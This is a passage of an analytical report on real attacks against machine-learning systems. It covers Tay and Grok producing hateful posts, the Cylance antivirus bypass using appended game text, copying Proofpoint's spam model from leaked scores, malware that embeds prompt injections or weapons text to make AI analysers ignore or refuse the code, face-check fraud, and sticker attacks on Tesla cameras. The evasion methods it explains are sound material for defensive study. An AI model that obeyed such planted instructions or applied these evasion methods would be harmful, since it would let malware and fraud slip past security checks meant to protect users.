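In the standard account, given in the MITRE ATLAS catalogue, users exploited Tay's "repeat after me" function to skew its dataset towards racist language, which Tay then repeated unprompted to innocent users. *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (2025) also states that Tay trained on the messages people sent it. If this is right, Tay was a clear example of poisoned feedback data.

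There are two other explanations, and a simple model helps to separate them from learning. Tay's reply r depended on the user's message m, on any store S of conversations it could search, and on its internal settings θ:

r = f(m, S, θ)

Suppose a user dictated a racist slogan to Tay. If Tay only echoed it, the slogan appeared in the reply but left Tay's stored data and model parameters unchanged, so the next user would notice nothing. If Tay learned from it, the slogan entered the stored data or altered the parameters, and could resurface in a conversation with someone else. The offensive material may also have come from Tay's source text, in which case it was already in the stored data or parameters before the first user arrived.

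There is good evidence that many of Tay's offensive tweets repeated its users' words. In flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), the security writer Davi Ottenheimer reported that he had analysed tens of thousands of Tay's tweets and that users had almost always dictated the objectionable ones. He noticed that attackers took screenshots of only the last step, which made a dictated sentence look like Tay's own. He published only a small sample, which he admitted was not random. But The Verge also searched Tay's tweets for *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) and found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had typed.

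Thomas's change of mind is even more persuasive. He first wrote that the dictated phrases had entered Tay's language system and could be reused. He withdrew the claim after he looked for later tweets that reused them and found none.

His explanation of where the function came from is less convincing. In a second post, *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (Exploring Possibility Space, 2016), he argued that Microsoft had left in a rule from ALICE, an older chatbot that used hand-written rules. But the rule he found for "repeat after me" produced a refusal to play word games, and the online version of ALICE answered with three dots. It echoed users only when given a different command, "repeat this". The link to ALICE is therefore a guess, though Tay's echoing is well documented without it.

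Tay also made remarks that users had not told it to repeat. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Thomas checked a cached copy of the thread and found no "repeat after me" before the reply. The Verge found that Tay had called feminism a "cult" but also tweeted "i love feminism now". It also found that Tay had both praised and insulted Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, without anyone dictating those remarks.

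Such tweets are usually cited as evidence that Tay learned, but they show only that nobody dictated them at that moment. Proving that it learned would require a phrase that one user fed to Tay and that Tay later used with another. The published evidence for learning is indirect. Microsoft advertised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", and the head of XiaoIce's development team had described that bot as being in a "self-learning and self-growing loop". An article archived by the AI Incident Database quotes Dennis Mortensen, who ran a company that made an AI scheduling assistant, as saying that the system took in the exact conversations people had with it, but he was inferring this from XiaoIce. These statements are evidence of what Microsoft intended, but they don't establish that users' words changed Tay's replies to other people within 16 hours.

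A commenter on Thomas's blog, who claimed to have worked on Tay, wrote that it was not AI but "a search engine". Nobody has confirmed the commenter's identity. The description fits Neff and Nagy's account of stored and ranked conversations, but even if accurate, it would not establish whether Tay was repeating what users had just told it, because a search engine can return text added a minute ago. *Those Aren't Your Memories, They're Somebody Else's* (2023), a study of false information planted in a chatbot's memory, treats Tay as the closest public precedent for its own attack, which did not change the model's parameters.

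*TayAndYou*, by the software developer who writes as Smerity, argues that most of the Tay replies that drew attention, whether clever or offensive, were near copies of old tweets in its source text. Smerity showed that one reply duplicated a tweet from a month earlier, and thought it "entirely possible" that Tay did no learning at all after its release. That reply was witty rather than hateful, so it only weakly supports his conclusion that Tay was "toxic before human contact". Still, old tweets would easily explain why Tay contradicted itself on feminism, since Twitter contained every opinion on the subject. They are probably a better explanation than learning for the tweets that users hadn't dictated, because learning would have had to work within hours.

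For contrast, Thomas cites a hobbyist's bot whose developer had better evidence of where its remarks came from. The bot began making racist remarks a day or two after he switched it on, and he used the logs to trace them to one particularly vitriolic user. Months later, the bot still made them occasionally.

Outsiders had no such logs for Tay. Gizmodo noted that Microsoft had deleted virtually all the offensive tweets, though a few survived as screenshots. A writer in Prospect argued that Microsoft should put Tay back online because its 96,000 tweets could be valuable research data. Microsoft described the training material only as "relevant public data" that it had "modeled, cleaned, and filtered". It never disclosed which vulnerability users had exploited, or whether their messages changed what Tay said to others.

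The poisoning in MITRE's account remains unproven. MITRE D3FEND's *Poison Training Data* defines the technique as modifying a dataset or its labels, which a chatbot doesn't do when it only repeats a user's words.

### Why the cause matters for the repair

In 2018 MIT Technology Review's *Microsoft's neo-Nazi sexbot was a great lesson for makers of AI assistants* said that users could game Tay into "learning or repeating" offensive phrases. Learning and repeating need different repairs. If a bot only repeats what users type, an engineer can remove that function, and none of the trolls' text remains in the system. If it stores users' remarks for reuse, someone has to find and delete the offensive ones. If training on those remarks has changed the model's parameters, the company must remove the data and retrain the model, or restore a version from before the attack.

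Finding the bad data may be the hardest part. The Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016) pointed out that a system's bad behaviour might result from thousands of small things it had learned rather than from any single message.

When the source text itself is offensive, the developer has to clean it and rebuild the bot, and keeping trolls away would not help. Lee wrote that Microsoft was working on "the specific vulnerability" the attack had exposed, which sounds more like a faulty function than a corrupted model. But New America reports that Microsoft took Tay offline permanently, so outsiders never had a repaired version to test.

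Whatever the mechanism, people did attack Tay. They shared instructions for making a live product publish racist text under Microsoft's name, which counts as an attack on a system in use even if most of them did it for fun. Calling it "coordinated" may suggest more planning than there was, since BuzzFeed News describes people joining in as word spread. If the echo feature explains most of the damage, the attackers used it as it was built to work, without changing the model or causing it to misjudge anything.

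Microsoft could have known about this danger. Ingram recalled that Coca-Cola had launched a bot the year before to retweet fans' messages, and that the publisher Gawker Media had got the bot to retweet passages from *Mein Kampf*. Technology analyst Azeem Azhar suggested that Microsoft could have blocked certain terms, narrowed the range of replies or had people moderate Tay for the first few days. Blocking terms would have caught many of the worst tweets, whether they came from an echo, a learned phrase or an old tweet.

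### Grok in July 2025

Nine years later, another chatbot praised Hitler on the same social network, by then called X. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users who mention it in a thread. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI paused Grok's replies that evening, deleted some of the posts and apologised a few days later.

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces much of xAI's statement. According to the statement, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July the company changed some of the code that prepares Grok's input, accidentally restoring a set of old instructions that stayed live for 16 hours. To find the cause of Grok's behavior, staff ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see how the replies changed. They blamed three passages. One told Grok to tell it like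 it is and not be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its reply. The third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

xAI said these lines made Grok give more weight to matching the earlier posts in a thread than to responding responsibly, and made it reinforce any leanings users had already shown, including hate speech in the same thread. In the terms used for Tay, the thread was part of m, and a bad m was enough to produce a bad r. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*, the company said the fault was "independent of the underlying language model". xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and promised to publish the new instructions.

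The timing in this account roughly matches PolitiFact's reporting. Sixteen hours after 11 p.m. Pacific time is 6 p.m. Eastern time the next day, about when PolitiFact says Grok began posting that its earlier messages had been an error. Those posts attributed the error to "an earlier model iteration", which contradicts xAI, but they are weak evidence because a chatbot generates explanations of its own faults the same way it generates any other text.

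There is reason for some doubt about xAI's account. The company was responsible for Grok, and a stray piece of code is less embarrassing than a badly trained model. Daily Dot reported that users had found strange Grok replies dating back to 5 July, two days before the faulty update and one day after Musk announced a significant improvement to Grok. An earlier change may therefore have contributed, although this does not refute xAI's account, since strange replies are not necessarily hateful. In any case, the instructions cannot be the whole cause, because they could lead the model to praise Hitler only if it was already capable of doing so.

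It is doubtful that this was an attack. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager "to be manipulated", and some users certainly provoked it. Daily Dot traces the episode to an account under the name "Cindy Steinberg", which was probably fake. Whoever ran that account may have been trying to provoke people rather than Grok, and many users joined in only after Grok's replies had become news. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers manipulation through earlier messages in a thread, but it presupposes an adversary. If xAI's account is right, Grok could have produced extremist replies without one. Someone could post an extremist opinion with no thought of Grok, another user could ask Grok about it, and the instructions would lead Grok to answer in the same tone. Engadget reports that some of the replies contained Nazi references that nobody had prompted.

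People attacked Tay deliberately, while those who exploited Grok may have been only opportunists, but in both cases the public's words could reach the output without any training on them. Checks on training data would therefore have missed Tay's echoing of users and the fault that xAI described. Nobody has shown that trolls retrained Tay, so its record does not support the popular lesson that a crowd can retrain a chatbot in an afternoon. The hobbyist's bot suggests that this may be possible with a system that learns continuously from its users, but xAI's explanation of Grok involves no such learning.

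## 2019–2025: Malware and email filters defeated by studying their scores

Users cannot poison a model that does not learn from them, but such a model also stays the same while an attacker studies it. Around 2019, several antivirus companies sold products built on such models. Older antivirus programs relied mainly on signatures, which are patterns taken from known malware, and a criminal could often get past them by changing a few bytes of a file. The newer products used a classifier trained on many malicious and harmless files, which was supposed to recognise malware that nobody had seen before. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, quoted one vendor, Cylance, as claiming that AI could "truly predict attacks by weeks, months, or even years ahead of a campaign".

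The claim had some basis. Researchers changed a single byte of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, and Cylance's product still flagged it as malicious. They thought more than half of competing products would have done worse. They then got the same file past Cylance by adding text from a video game.

### Game text in malicious files

Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight Cyber, a security company in Sydney, wanted to test products that depended almost entirely on a learned model. According to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, they chose Cylance because it was respected and easy to download. They had also tried to get a product from its competitor CrowdStrike, but found that harder. The project took about a week, including the write-up, and the two described themselves as "not AI experts".

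According to Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), Cylance installed its model on each customer's computer, so anyone with a copy of the product could take the model apart. This gave Skylight's researchers something close to white-box access without inside help. The product could also keep a detailed log that showed the score of every file it examined, from −1000 (most malicious) to +1000 (most harmless). The altered copy of Mimikatz scored −852. The researchers then worked out how to run the scoring component by itself, so they could change a file and see the new score at once.

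The product turned each file into a list x of about 7,000 numbers, called features. These recorded such things as how many sections the file had, when its maker had built it and which system functions it called on. Three tables of learned numbers (matrices A, B and C) then reduced the list to a single score s:

s = g(C · g(B · g(A · x)))

Multiplying by A turned the 7,000 features into 256 numbers, multiplying by B turned those into another 256, and multiplying by C reduced them to one. After each multiplication, a function g mapped the results into a fixed range. The model scored a file from its contents without running it, so an attacker who could change x without changing what the program did could also change the verdict.

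Most of the features are hard to change without breaking the program, but the ones based on text are easy to change. Cylance's software checked every piece of readable text in the file against a long list, and each match raised or lowered some of the features. Adding text to the end of a file doesn't affect how the program runs.

The researchers still had to find text that would raise the score. They could not read the model's list because it was stored only in scrambled form. But the product also had a few dozen exceptions, families of programs for which it would override the model's classification, and one of these was a popular online game. The researchers guessed that Cylance had wrongly blocked the game at some point, made an exception for it, and later retrained the model to treat it as safe. If so, the retraining might have biased the model too strongly towards text from the game.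 They bought the game, copied the text out of its main program and added it to the end of Mimikatz, which raised the score from −852 to 999.

Nobody at Cylance has confirmed that history. In September 2019 Skylight Cyber revealed that the game was Rocket League and that many others, including Fortnite, worked just as well. The bias was therefore probably towards text common in games generally, rather than one game that had caused trouble.

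A toy detector shows how such a bias can arise. Suppose it adds up points and blocks any file with a total below zero. A password stealer gets −6 for reading saved passwords and −3 for hiding its window, for a total of −9. In the training files, menu phrases such as "choose your car" appeared only in harmless games, so training has given each phrase +0.5. The attacker adds 30 such phrases, worth 15 points, which raises the total to +6. The file now passes and still steals passwords.

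The toy detector's weights fit every file in its training set. In those files, game menus were a sign of safety because no malware author had yet had a reason to include them. They stopped being a reliable sign once an attacker knew about the pattern. Spammers had exploited the same weakness by padding their messages with ordinary words, and Cylance's much larger model had it too.

Skylight Cyber cut the added text from about 5 MB to 60 KB by removing everything that was not on Cylance's list. With this text added, the ten most common malware programs of May 2019 all got through. The researchers then tried 384 malicious files from online collections. When they added the text several times over, the product marked 340 of the files (88.54%) as harmless. Security Affairs' *BlackBerry Cylance addresses AI-based antivirus engine bypass* gives a lower figure of just over 83%, which is probably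 the result of adding the text once. The researchers also ran some of the altered programs on machines protected by Cylance, and no other part of the product stopped them.

### The dispute over the word "universal"

Skylight Cyber called its method a universal bypass. BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, replied three days later that it was not. It said that the technique defeated one of the product's anti-malware components "in certain circumstances", and that customers also had other protections, such as controls on scripts and memory use.

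The two companies used the word differently. Skylight Cyber meant that one piece of text worked on almost any malicious file, whereas an expert had to fit earlier tricks to each file. BlackBerry meant that the method did not defeat the whole product every time. Both statements can be true, although Skylight Cyber's tests on protected machines somewhat weaken BlackBerry's argument about the product's other components.

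The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which publishes warnings about software flaws with US government sponsorship, issued an advisory on 1 August 2019, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). CISA referred readers to it in a government alert, *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019). CERT/CC put the reported success rate at about 85%, noted that Cylance's internal tests had found 50%, and concluded that an attacker would need little effort "either way". This seems right, because even at a 50% success rate, somebody with a copy of the product can test each file before sending it and use only those that pass.

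BlackBerry made three changes, which are easiest to follow on the toy detector:

- Checks in the software that reads the file, to detect tampering with features. If the toy detector ignores text tacked on after the end of the program, the password stealer's total goes back to −9.
- A stronger model that notices when some features have far too much weight in the total. If all text together can add at most 4 points, the total is −5 and the file stays blocked.
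- Removal of the features that were easiest to tamper with. If menu phrases no longer count at all, the attacker gains nothing by adding them, but the detector may go back to blocking some real games.

This went further than the quick fix Ashkenazy had feared, a blacklist of the known text, which he said an attacker would easily defeat. He thought a proper repair meant choosing new features, relying much less on text, and then retraining and testing the model. CERT/CC expected the patch to stop Skylight Cyber's particular text and to make similar tricks harder to find. But it thought an attacker could "almost certainly" still fool the model through the remaining features, because other researchers had fooled similar neural networks in areas such as face recognition. It said it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files made tampering harder.

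The evidence that the repair worked is mixed. BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019), dated 6 September, reports that SE Labs, a testing company, attacked the updated enterprise product with Skylight Cyber's technique and others like it, and that the product detected every altered file. BlackBerry commissioned the test and does not say how many files were used, but the result suggests that the fix covered more than one list of words. On 7 September, seven weeks after BlackBerry had announced a fix, Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition. Its researchers had no access to the enterprise edition, so they could not test it.

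Loeb called Skylight Cyber "completely irresponsible" for publishing without warning Cylance first. Ashkenazy answered that they had not considered the bypass a software vulnerability. He was right that there was no programming mistake to report, but that did not make customers any safer. Skylight Cyber at first withheld the name of the game and the list of text. Its decision to release both in September is harder to defend, since by its own account home users were still exposed.

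This was a strong live-product test because the researchers attacked the product that customers used and reported results for hundreds of files. It is weaker evidence about other companies' products, which Skylight Cyber did not test. Ashkenazy thought that Symantec and Trend Micro gave their models too little weight to be at risk. None of the companies or agencies involved reported that a criminal had used the bypass. Somebody may have done so unnoticed after September 2019, when the text was public, though criminals usually have simpler ways to get past a filter.

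### A copy of Proofpoint's spam model

Cylance's attackers had the model on their own computer. Email filters normally run on servers that outsiders cannot inspect, but in 2019 two researchers showed that this does not protect a filter if its scores leak out.

The filter belonged to Proofpoint, which sells email security to organisations. NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes the attack in two sentences and links to the researchers' code and conference slides. Positive Technologies' database lists the researchers as Nick Landers (*PT-2020-10610 · Proofpoint · Proofpoint Email Protection*, 2020) and Will Pearce (*Will Pearce*).

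Proofpoint's product wrote details of its spam scoring into the headers of each email, technical lines that most people never see, so that customers' other systems could use them. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains how outsiders could obtain these headers. If someone wrote to an address that did not exist, a mail server further down the line might return the message with the scores still attached.

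An attacker can learn much more from a filter's scores than from its verdicts. The toy spam filter from the start of this report blocks any message that scores above 3, and its weights are 3 for "winner" and −1 for "regards". A spammer sends one message with "winner" and another with "winner" and "regards". Both arrive, so he can't tell from the verdicts whether "regards" affects the score. But if he can see the scores, 3 and 2, he knows that "regards" has a weight of −1. For a filter this simple, he can work out every weight by adding one word at a time.

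A real filter is more complicated, because the effect of one word may depend on the others. The attacker therefore trains a model of his own to imitate it:

1. He collects many messages x₁, x₂, … together with the scores s₁, s₂, … that the filter gave them.
2. He trains a copy, a function c, on these pairs, with the filter's own scores as the labels. Training minimises the total of the squared errors, Σ (c(xᵢ) − sᵢ)².
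3. He examines the copy to see which words and phrases improve a message's score.
4. He rewrites his message and scores each draft on the copy, as often as he likes, without the filter's operator seeing any of it.
5. He sends the version that did best.

The last step works only if the copy resembles the original closely enough on messages like the attacker's, though it doesn't need to be accurate for all mail. Graham-Cumming's imaginary spammer of 2004 followed much the same plan, but he learned only whether each message had arrived.

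Proofpoint played down the danger, rating its severity 3.7 out of 10, or "low". The researchers had copied an interim score from the company's spam engine, and the product did not use this score directly to block anything. The engine did not look for malware, which separate checks handled. Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers also had a newer engine that adjusted itself continually for each recipient.

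An engine that differs from one recipient to the next is a real obstacle, since scores collected from one mailbox are little help in predicting scores in another. Frequent updates are a weaker objection, because an attacker who could still collect scores could train a new copy when the old one went out of date. Proofpoint did not dispute that the copying had worked, and its own severity rating lists the report as confirmed and the exploit as functional.

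Proofpoint advised customers to turn on a setting that rejects mail to non-existent addresses before it reaches the server that would bounce it. Customers could also remove the scores from the headers, which the company said would not make the filter less effective. Both measures keep the scores from outside senders without changing the model. The database entry classes the weakness as an "incorrect comparison", a category meant for programming errors, although the flaw was that outside senders could see how the product had scored their mail.

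Like Skylight Cyber's, this test used a live product, which supplied the researchers' scores. It was less informative, however, because neither the database entry nor Proofpoint's reply includes how many of the tuned emails got through, or how many would have got through without tuning. Neither includes any report of criminals using the attack. Such an attack would be hard to spot because the early stages look like ordinary mail to wrong addresses and the rest happens on the attacker's own computer.

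### Malware that addresses AI analysers

By 2025 many security analysts were giving suspicious programs to large language models and asking what the code did. Some malware authors responded by adding text to their programs for the model to read. Like the game text, it does nothing when the program runs. This is a form of indirect prompt injection, which has also affected AI assistants outside security work.

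Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a malware sample that an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded to VirusTotal in early June 2025. Its author had named it Skynet and included a passage instructing any AI system to forget its earlier instructions and reply that it had detected no malware. The researchers tried it on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1. Both ignored the passage and continued the analysis.

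Skynet looked unfinished. It collected private files from the computer but only printed them on the screen, and it set up a hidden network connection that it never used. Check Point Research thought it was a prototype or an experiment, and it has no known victims, so it hardly counts as a real-world attack.

It was not the first of its kind either. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, a study for the security company Cisco Talos, Fetterman (2026) identifies the first as FRUITSHELL, a short script from early 2025 that lets an attacker control a computer remotely. The script begins with a comment, addressed to AI systems, claiming that it only generates prime numbers, though it contains no code for doing so. Google's threat researchers reported that attackers were using it. Over the following 15 months, Fetterman found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at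 least four authors. Copying a comment takes almost no effort, so its spread is not evidence that it worked.

In 2026 such text turned up in larger campaigns, and some malware authors tried to make the model refuse to analyze the code instead of asking it for a clean verdict. Hades, a program that steals passwords and access keys from software developers, spread through PyPI, the public library from which Python programmers install code. SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions* reports that the security company Socket found 37 infected files there, then 23 more infected versions the next day. Hades put fake instructions and text about nuclear and biological weapons ahead of its malicious code. This text was meant to trigger a model's safety training so that it would stop reading before it reached the code.

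Some evidence suggests that this can work. Report's *Hackers use nuclear weapon prompts to bypass AI safety systems* (2026), a news agency story based on Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts*, says that Anthropic's Claude halted its analysis in a test. Socket is more cautious. In an assessment quoted in Schneier's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026), it says that the text might disrupt a badly built scanner that passes the start of a file straight to a language model, but that ordinary detection methods would still find the malware.

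State-linked groups have tried it too. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a Mac program that carries 38 fake system messages, and attributes it with high confidence to a group aligned with North Korea. The messages imitate the format of an analysis tool and report expired credentials, a full disk or a lack of memory, to make a language model stop its analysis as if its own session had failed. No conventional scanner on VirusTotal detected the program a month after it was uploaded, but the messages can't explain that, because they were written for language models. SentinelLABS does not report that they worked on any AI tool.

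The clearest real-world case is an attack on a target in Ukraine by UAC-0099, a group aligned with Russia, described in ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026). The group's script was meant to install a program that fetches more malware, and it contained a request for help building a nuclear weapon, again to provoke a refusal. ESET infers that the attackers expected an AI scanner, but does not say whether the script encountered one or how the scanner responded. It also mentions a malicious software package whose author repeated one flattering phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill a model's context window (the text it can process at once).

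Fetterman's study has the best data on success rates. It covers 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The most effective techniques pushed the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. They were much more successful than Skynet, but a security company ran these tests, and no defender has publicly reported missing an infection because of such text.

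How useful a 35% success rate is to an attacker depends on how the scanner handles refusals. If it lets a file through when the model refuses to answer, a refusal helps the attacker as much as a clean verdict. If it holds the file for a person to check, the attacker has only drawn attention to it. The text also has to be readable for the model to act on it, so, as Fetterman points out, a defender can always search for it. Harmless programs seldom contain notes telling an AI system not to examine them, and a simple rule that looks for such notes will catch many of the copied ones.

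## 2018–2026: Face checks, cars and traffic maps given false signals

Face checks, car cameras and traffic maps rely on signals that stand in for people, roads and queues of cars, whereas a virus scanner examines the program itself. An attacker who controls the signal usually doesn't need to tamper with the model, so most attacks on these systems are evasion attacks. The largest sum linked to any such attack comes from a tax fraud in Shanghai, though the figure is misleading.

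### Animated photographs in a Shanghai tax fraud

Many phone apps split a face check between two machines. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps*, describe the design: the phone takes pictures or a video, and a trusted server verifies them. Let v be the video and p the photograph on record. In a typical system, a model e turns each face into a list of numbers, and the server accepts the user if

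‖e(v) − e(p)‖ < t and L(v) = 1

The first condition means the two faces differ by less than a threshold t. L is the result of a liveness test, in which the user has to nod or blink, and is 1 if the movements look like those of a living person. The test is meant to stop people from holding up a photograph.

Neither condition tests whether v came from the phone's camera. A criminal group in Shanghai exploited that gap, according to Lan (2021), in *“人脸识别破解术”成黑产业,护“脸”亟须查缺补漏*, an investigation for the Xinhua Daily Telegraph, the newspaper of China's state news agency. Lan drew on the city's prosecutors and on a suspect who specialised in beating face checks. The fraud had five steps:

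1. The group bought high-definition portraits and identity details of strangers for 30 yuan (about $4.60) each.
2. An app animated each portrait, so that the face nodded, shook its head, blinked and opened its mouth.
3. The group registered shell companies on a government platform, which required a face check of the person registering. They used a modified phone whose camera never started, and the platform received the prepared video instead.
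4. They beat the face check of a second app, which manages electronic business licences. There they added the details of a "clerk", which let them use each company's licence.
5. The shell companies issued value-added tax invoices for business that had not taken place.

The invoices totaled more than 500 million yuan in face value, including tax. South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* converts this to $76.2 million and reports that prosecutors charged two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, who had been operating since 2018. MITRE has cited the case as an attack with "losses of over $77 million", and MITRE ATLAS states that the pair fraudulently collected that amount. The small difference between the dollar figures is probably due to the exchange rate.

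The $77 million is the total face value of the false invoices, not the sellers' income or the state's loss. A buyer typically pays a small fee for an invoice and uses it to claim a false expense. At a tax rate of 25%, a false expense of 100,000 yuan saves the buyer 25,000 yuan. If buyers had used every invoice this way, the state would have lost roughly 125 million yuan, or $19 million. The South China Morning Post gives the group's own earnings only as "millions of yuan".

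MITRE ATLAS also lists the target as the Shanghai tax office's facial recognition service. In Lan's more detailed account, the group fooled the company registration platform and the licence app. The tax system then accepted invoices from companies that appeared to be properly registered.

This was clearly a real-world attack. At a later press conference, the same prosecutors said that the people who beat the face checks had also done so for other customers, on government, security, payment and shopping apps (Yuan, 2021, *虹口检察院通报侵犯公民个人信息犯罪新类型案件*). The attackers faced criminal liability for misusing personal information, rather than for anything to do with AI.

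The model that compared faces probably made no mistake, since the video did show the person whose identity the group had bought. The liveness test failed because it accepted an animated photograph. The system did not check that the video came from a working camera on an unmodified phone.

Lan describes a test that did fool the face comparison itself. RealAI, a company with roots at Tsinghua University, used one photograph of a phone's owner to compute a pattern for a pair of glasses. Someone else wearing the glasses could then pass as the owner, because the pattern moved e(v) close enough to e(p) in the formula. The researchers unlocked 19 smartphone models in 15 minutes and also got past more than ten financial and government apps.

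Criminals rarely needed such sophisticated methods. Zhang Xudong, a product manager at RealAI, told Lan that attackers were mainly faking a live person, although he saw a growing threat from the kind of attack his company had tested. The suspect said a job cost between 25 and 300 yuan. In an online chat group, a seller offered Lan a phone for 1,650 yuan (about $250), claiming it would skip the face check in any installed app. Sellers exaggerate, but the low prices suggest this was routine work.

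The experts Lan interviewed proposed that phone makers build in a module to stop software from replacing the camera's picture, that apps refuse to run on simulated phones, and that more phones capture faces in three dimensions. Lan does not report whether the platform made any of these changes.

MITRE ATLAS now also recommends software that detects deepfakes (artificial images or video of a person) from signs such as unnatural facial movements. This would help against a crude animation but not against a genuine recording of the victim. The detector is also another classifier whose output depends on whatever video it receives.

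The weakness outlasted the Shanghai group. Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC* reports that the catalogue later accepted a scenario from iProov, a company that sells face checks, in which the attacker again uses software to replace the live camera feed. The company's own red team produced the scenario, so it is evidence that such an attack is possible, not that another fraud occurred.

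It is often hard to tell whether a face check was fooled. Caixin's *The Heated Fight Against Facial Recognition Scams* (2022) describes a Beijing woman, Li, who lost 430,000 yuan ($60,680) in June 2021. A caller posing as a police officer persuaded her to move her savings into a newly opened account, which scammers soon emptied. Li said a face check should have protected the transfer. The scammers may have used a video like those in Shanghai, or they may have tricked her into completing the check herself.

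### Wigs and forged licences at ID.me

An American fraudster deceived a face check without using any software. During the pandemic, California's Employment Development Department paid unemployment benefits to people whose identity a private company, ID.me, had verified by comparing a selfie with the photograph on an identity document. According to MITRE ATLAS, the fraudster obtained forged driving licences that combined stolen personal details with photographs of himself in wigs, then wore the matching wig for each selfie.

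*New Jersey Man Sentenced to 6.75 Years in Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of California, identifies him as Eric Jaklitsch of Elizabeth, New Jersey. Between October 2020 and December 2021 he filed at least 180 false claims for more than $7.5 million. The department approved dozens of them, and the bank posted debit cards to addresses he controlled. He withdrew the money from cash machines, and the actual losses were at least $3.4 million. His sentence, in May 2023, also covered a separate fraud against a federal loan programme.

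The evidence is better than in the Shanghai case because it comes from a completed prosecution and the sum is what he obtained. The case also shows that early estimates can mislead. Techdirt's *ID.me Doesn't Have Enough Humans To Backstop Its AI*, written before the sentencing, put the scheme at $2.5 million and his takings at about $900,000.

Again, the face comparison was correct, since both pictures showed the same man, but ID.me's system had accepted a false licence. The obvious missing check was to compare the licence photograph with the one the issuing state had on file. ID.me could also have searched its accounts for the same face, which might have linked many of the false identities despite the wigs.

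According to Techdirt, ID.me cited the case as an example of how well its systems worked, because it had referred the matter to the authorities. Prosecutors confirm that the company's internal investigation identified Jaklitsch. But that reflects better on its investigators than on its automated check, which had let him through repeatedly. It is also debatable whether his method counts as an attack on AI, since a tired clerk comparing the same two photographs would probably have approved him too.

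### Stickers on the road

The best-known attacks on cars were all tests. In 2019 researchers at a lab of the Chinese technology company Tencent put stickers on the road that made a Tesla steer into the oncoming lane. The car was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which finds the lane from the markings its cameras see. CyberScoop's *‘Small stickers’ were enough to trick a Tesla’s autopilot* reports that three stickers were enough and that the car was a Model S 75.

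Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) reported this alongside two other experiments, and some news reports conflated the three. In one, the researchers used ordinary hacking to break into the car's software, then steered the car with a wireless gamepad. Tesla replied that it had fixed the main flaw in 2017 and released a further update in 2018, before the laboratory reported its work. In the other, a specially computed image made the automatic wipers start on a dry windscreen. The researchers had shown the image on a television directly in front of the car, and Tesla reasonably answered that drivers would never encounter this.

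Tesla gave a similar answer about the stickers. It called them "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or brakes, and should always be ready to do so. This answer is weaker than the one about the wipers, because anyone can put stickers on a public road and the defence depends on the driver noticing in time that the car has started to follow the wrong line.

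The software therefore had no adequate second check of its own and depended on an attentive driver. InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane* quotes the laboratory's view that a car driving itself on ordinary roads must be able to recognise a lane meant for oncoming traffic. Tesla praised the effort and skill involved but decided that the report did not qualify for a payment under its bug bounty programme. South China Morning Post quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, as calling it "Solid work by Keen, as usual".

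### Tape on a speed sign

In February 2020 the security company McAfee published a test in which a strip of black tape about two inches long, stuck across the middle of the "3" on a 35 mph sign, made a Tesla's camera system read the limit as 85. The car then began to accelerate by itself.

The affected cars were a 2016 Model S and a 2016 Model X, both with a camera system from the Israeli company Mobileye that used its EyeQ3 chip. McAfee's researchers first built their own sign classifier with a webcam and computed stickers that would fool it. They then put those stickers in front of the Teslas to test whether an attack developed on a model they could inspect would work on one they could not. The stickers fooled the cars almost at once. The researchers then removed stickers one by one to find the point at which the attack failed, and ended with the single strip of tape.

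The car had a feature that could set the cruise control to the detected speed limit, and it responded to the false limit only when the driver first switched cruise control on with a double tap of the lever. The car then began accelerating toward 85 mph, but the researchers braked well before it reached that speed. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) therefore slightly overstates the result in reporting that the cars sped up by 50 mph.

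Mobileye said that the altered sign could also fool a human and that it did not consider tricking the camera an attack. The objection has merit, because the researchers' final alteration made a 3 look more like an 8 and was not an obscure pattern that only a neural network responds to. McAfee observed that many people failed to notice the alteration, but this does not answer the objection, since someone who misses the tape may also misread the number. However, a person who reads "85" on a street of shops and houses will usually conclude that the sign is wrong, while the car treated 85 as the speed limit.

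The missing check was any comparison with what the road's limit was likely to be. Suppose the car also has a map with speed limits, and it follows the rule

set speed = min(sign, map + 10)

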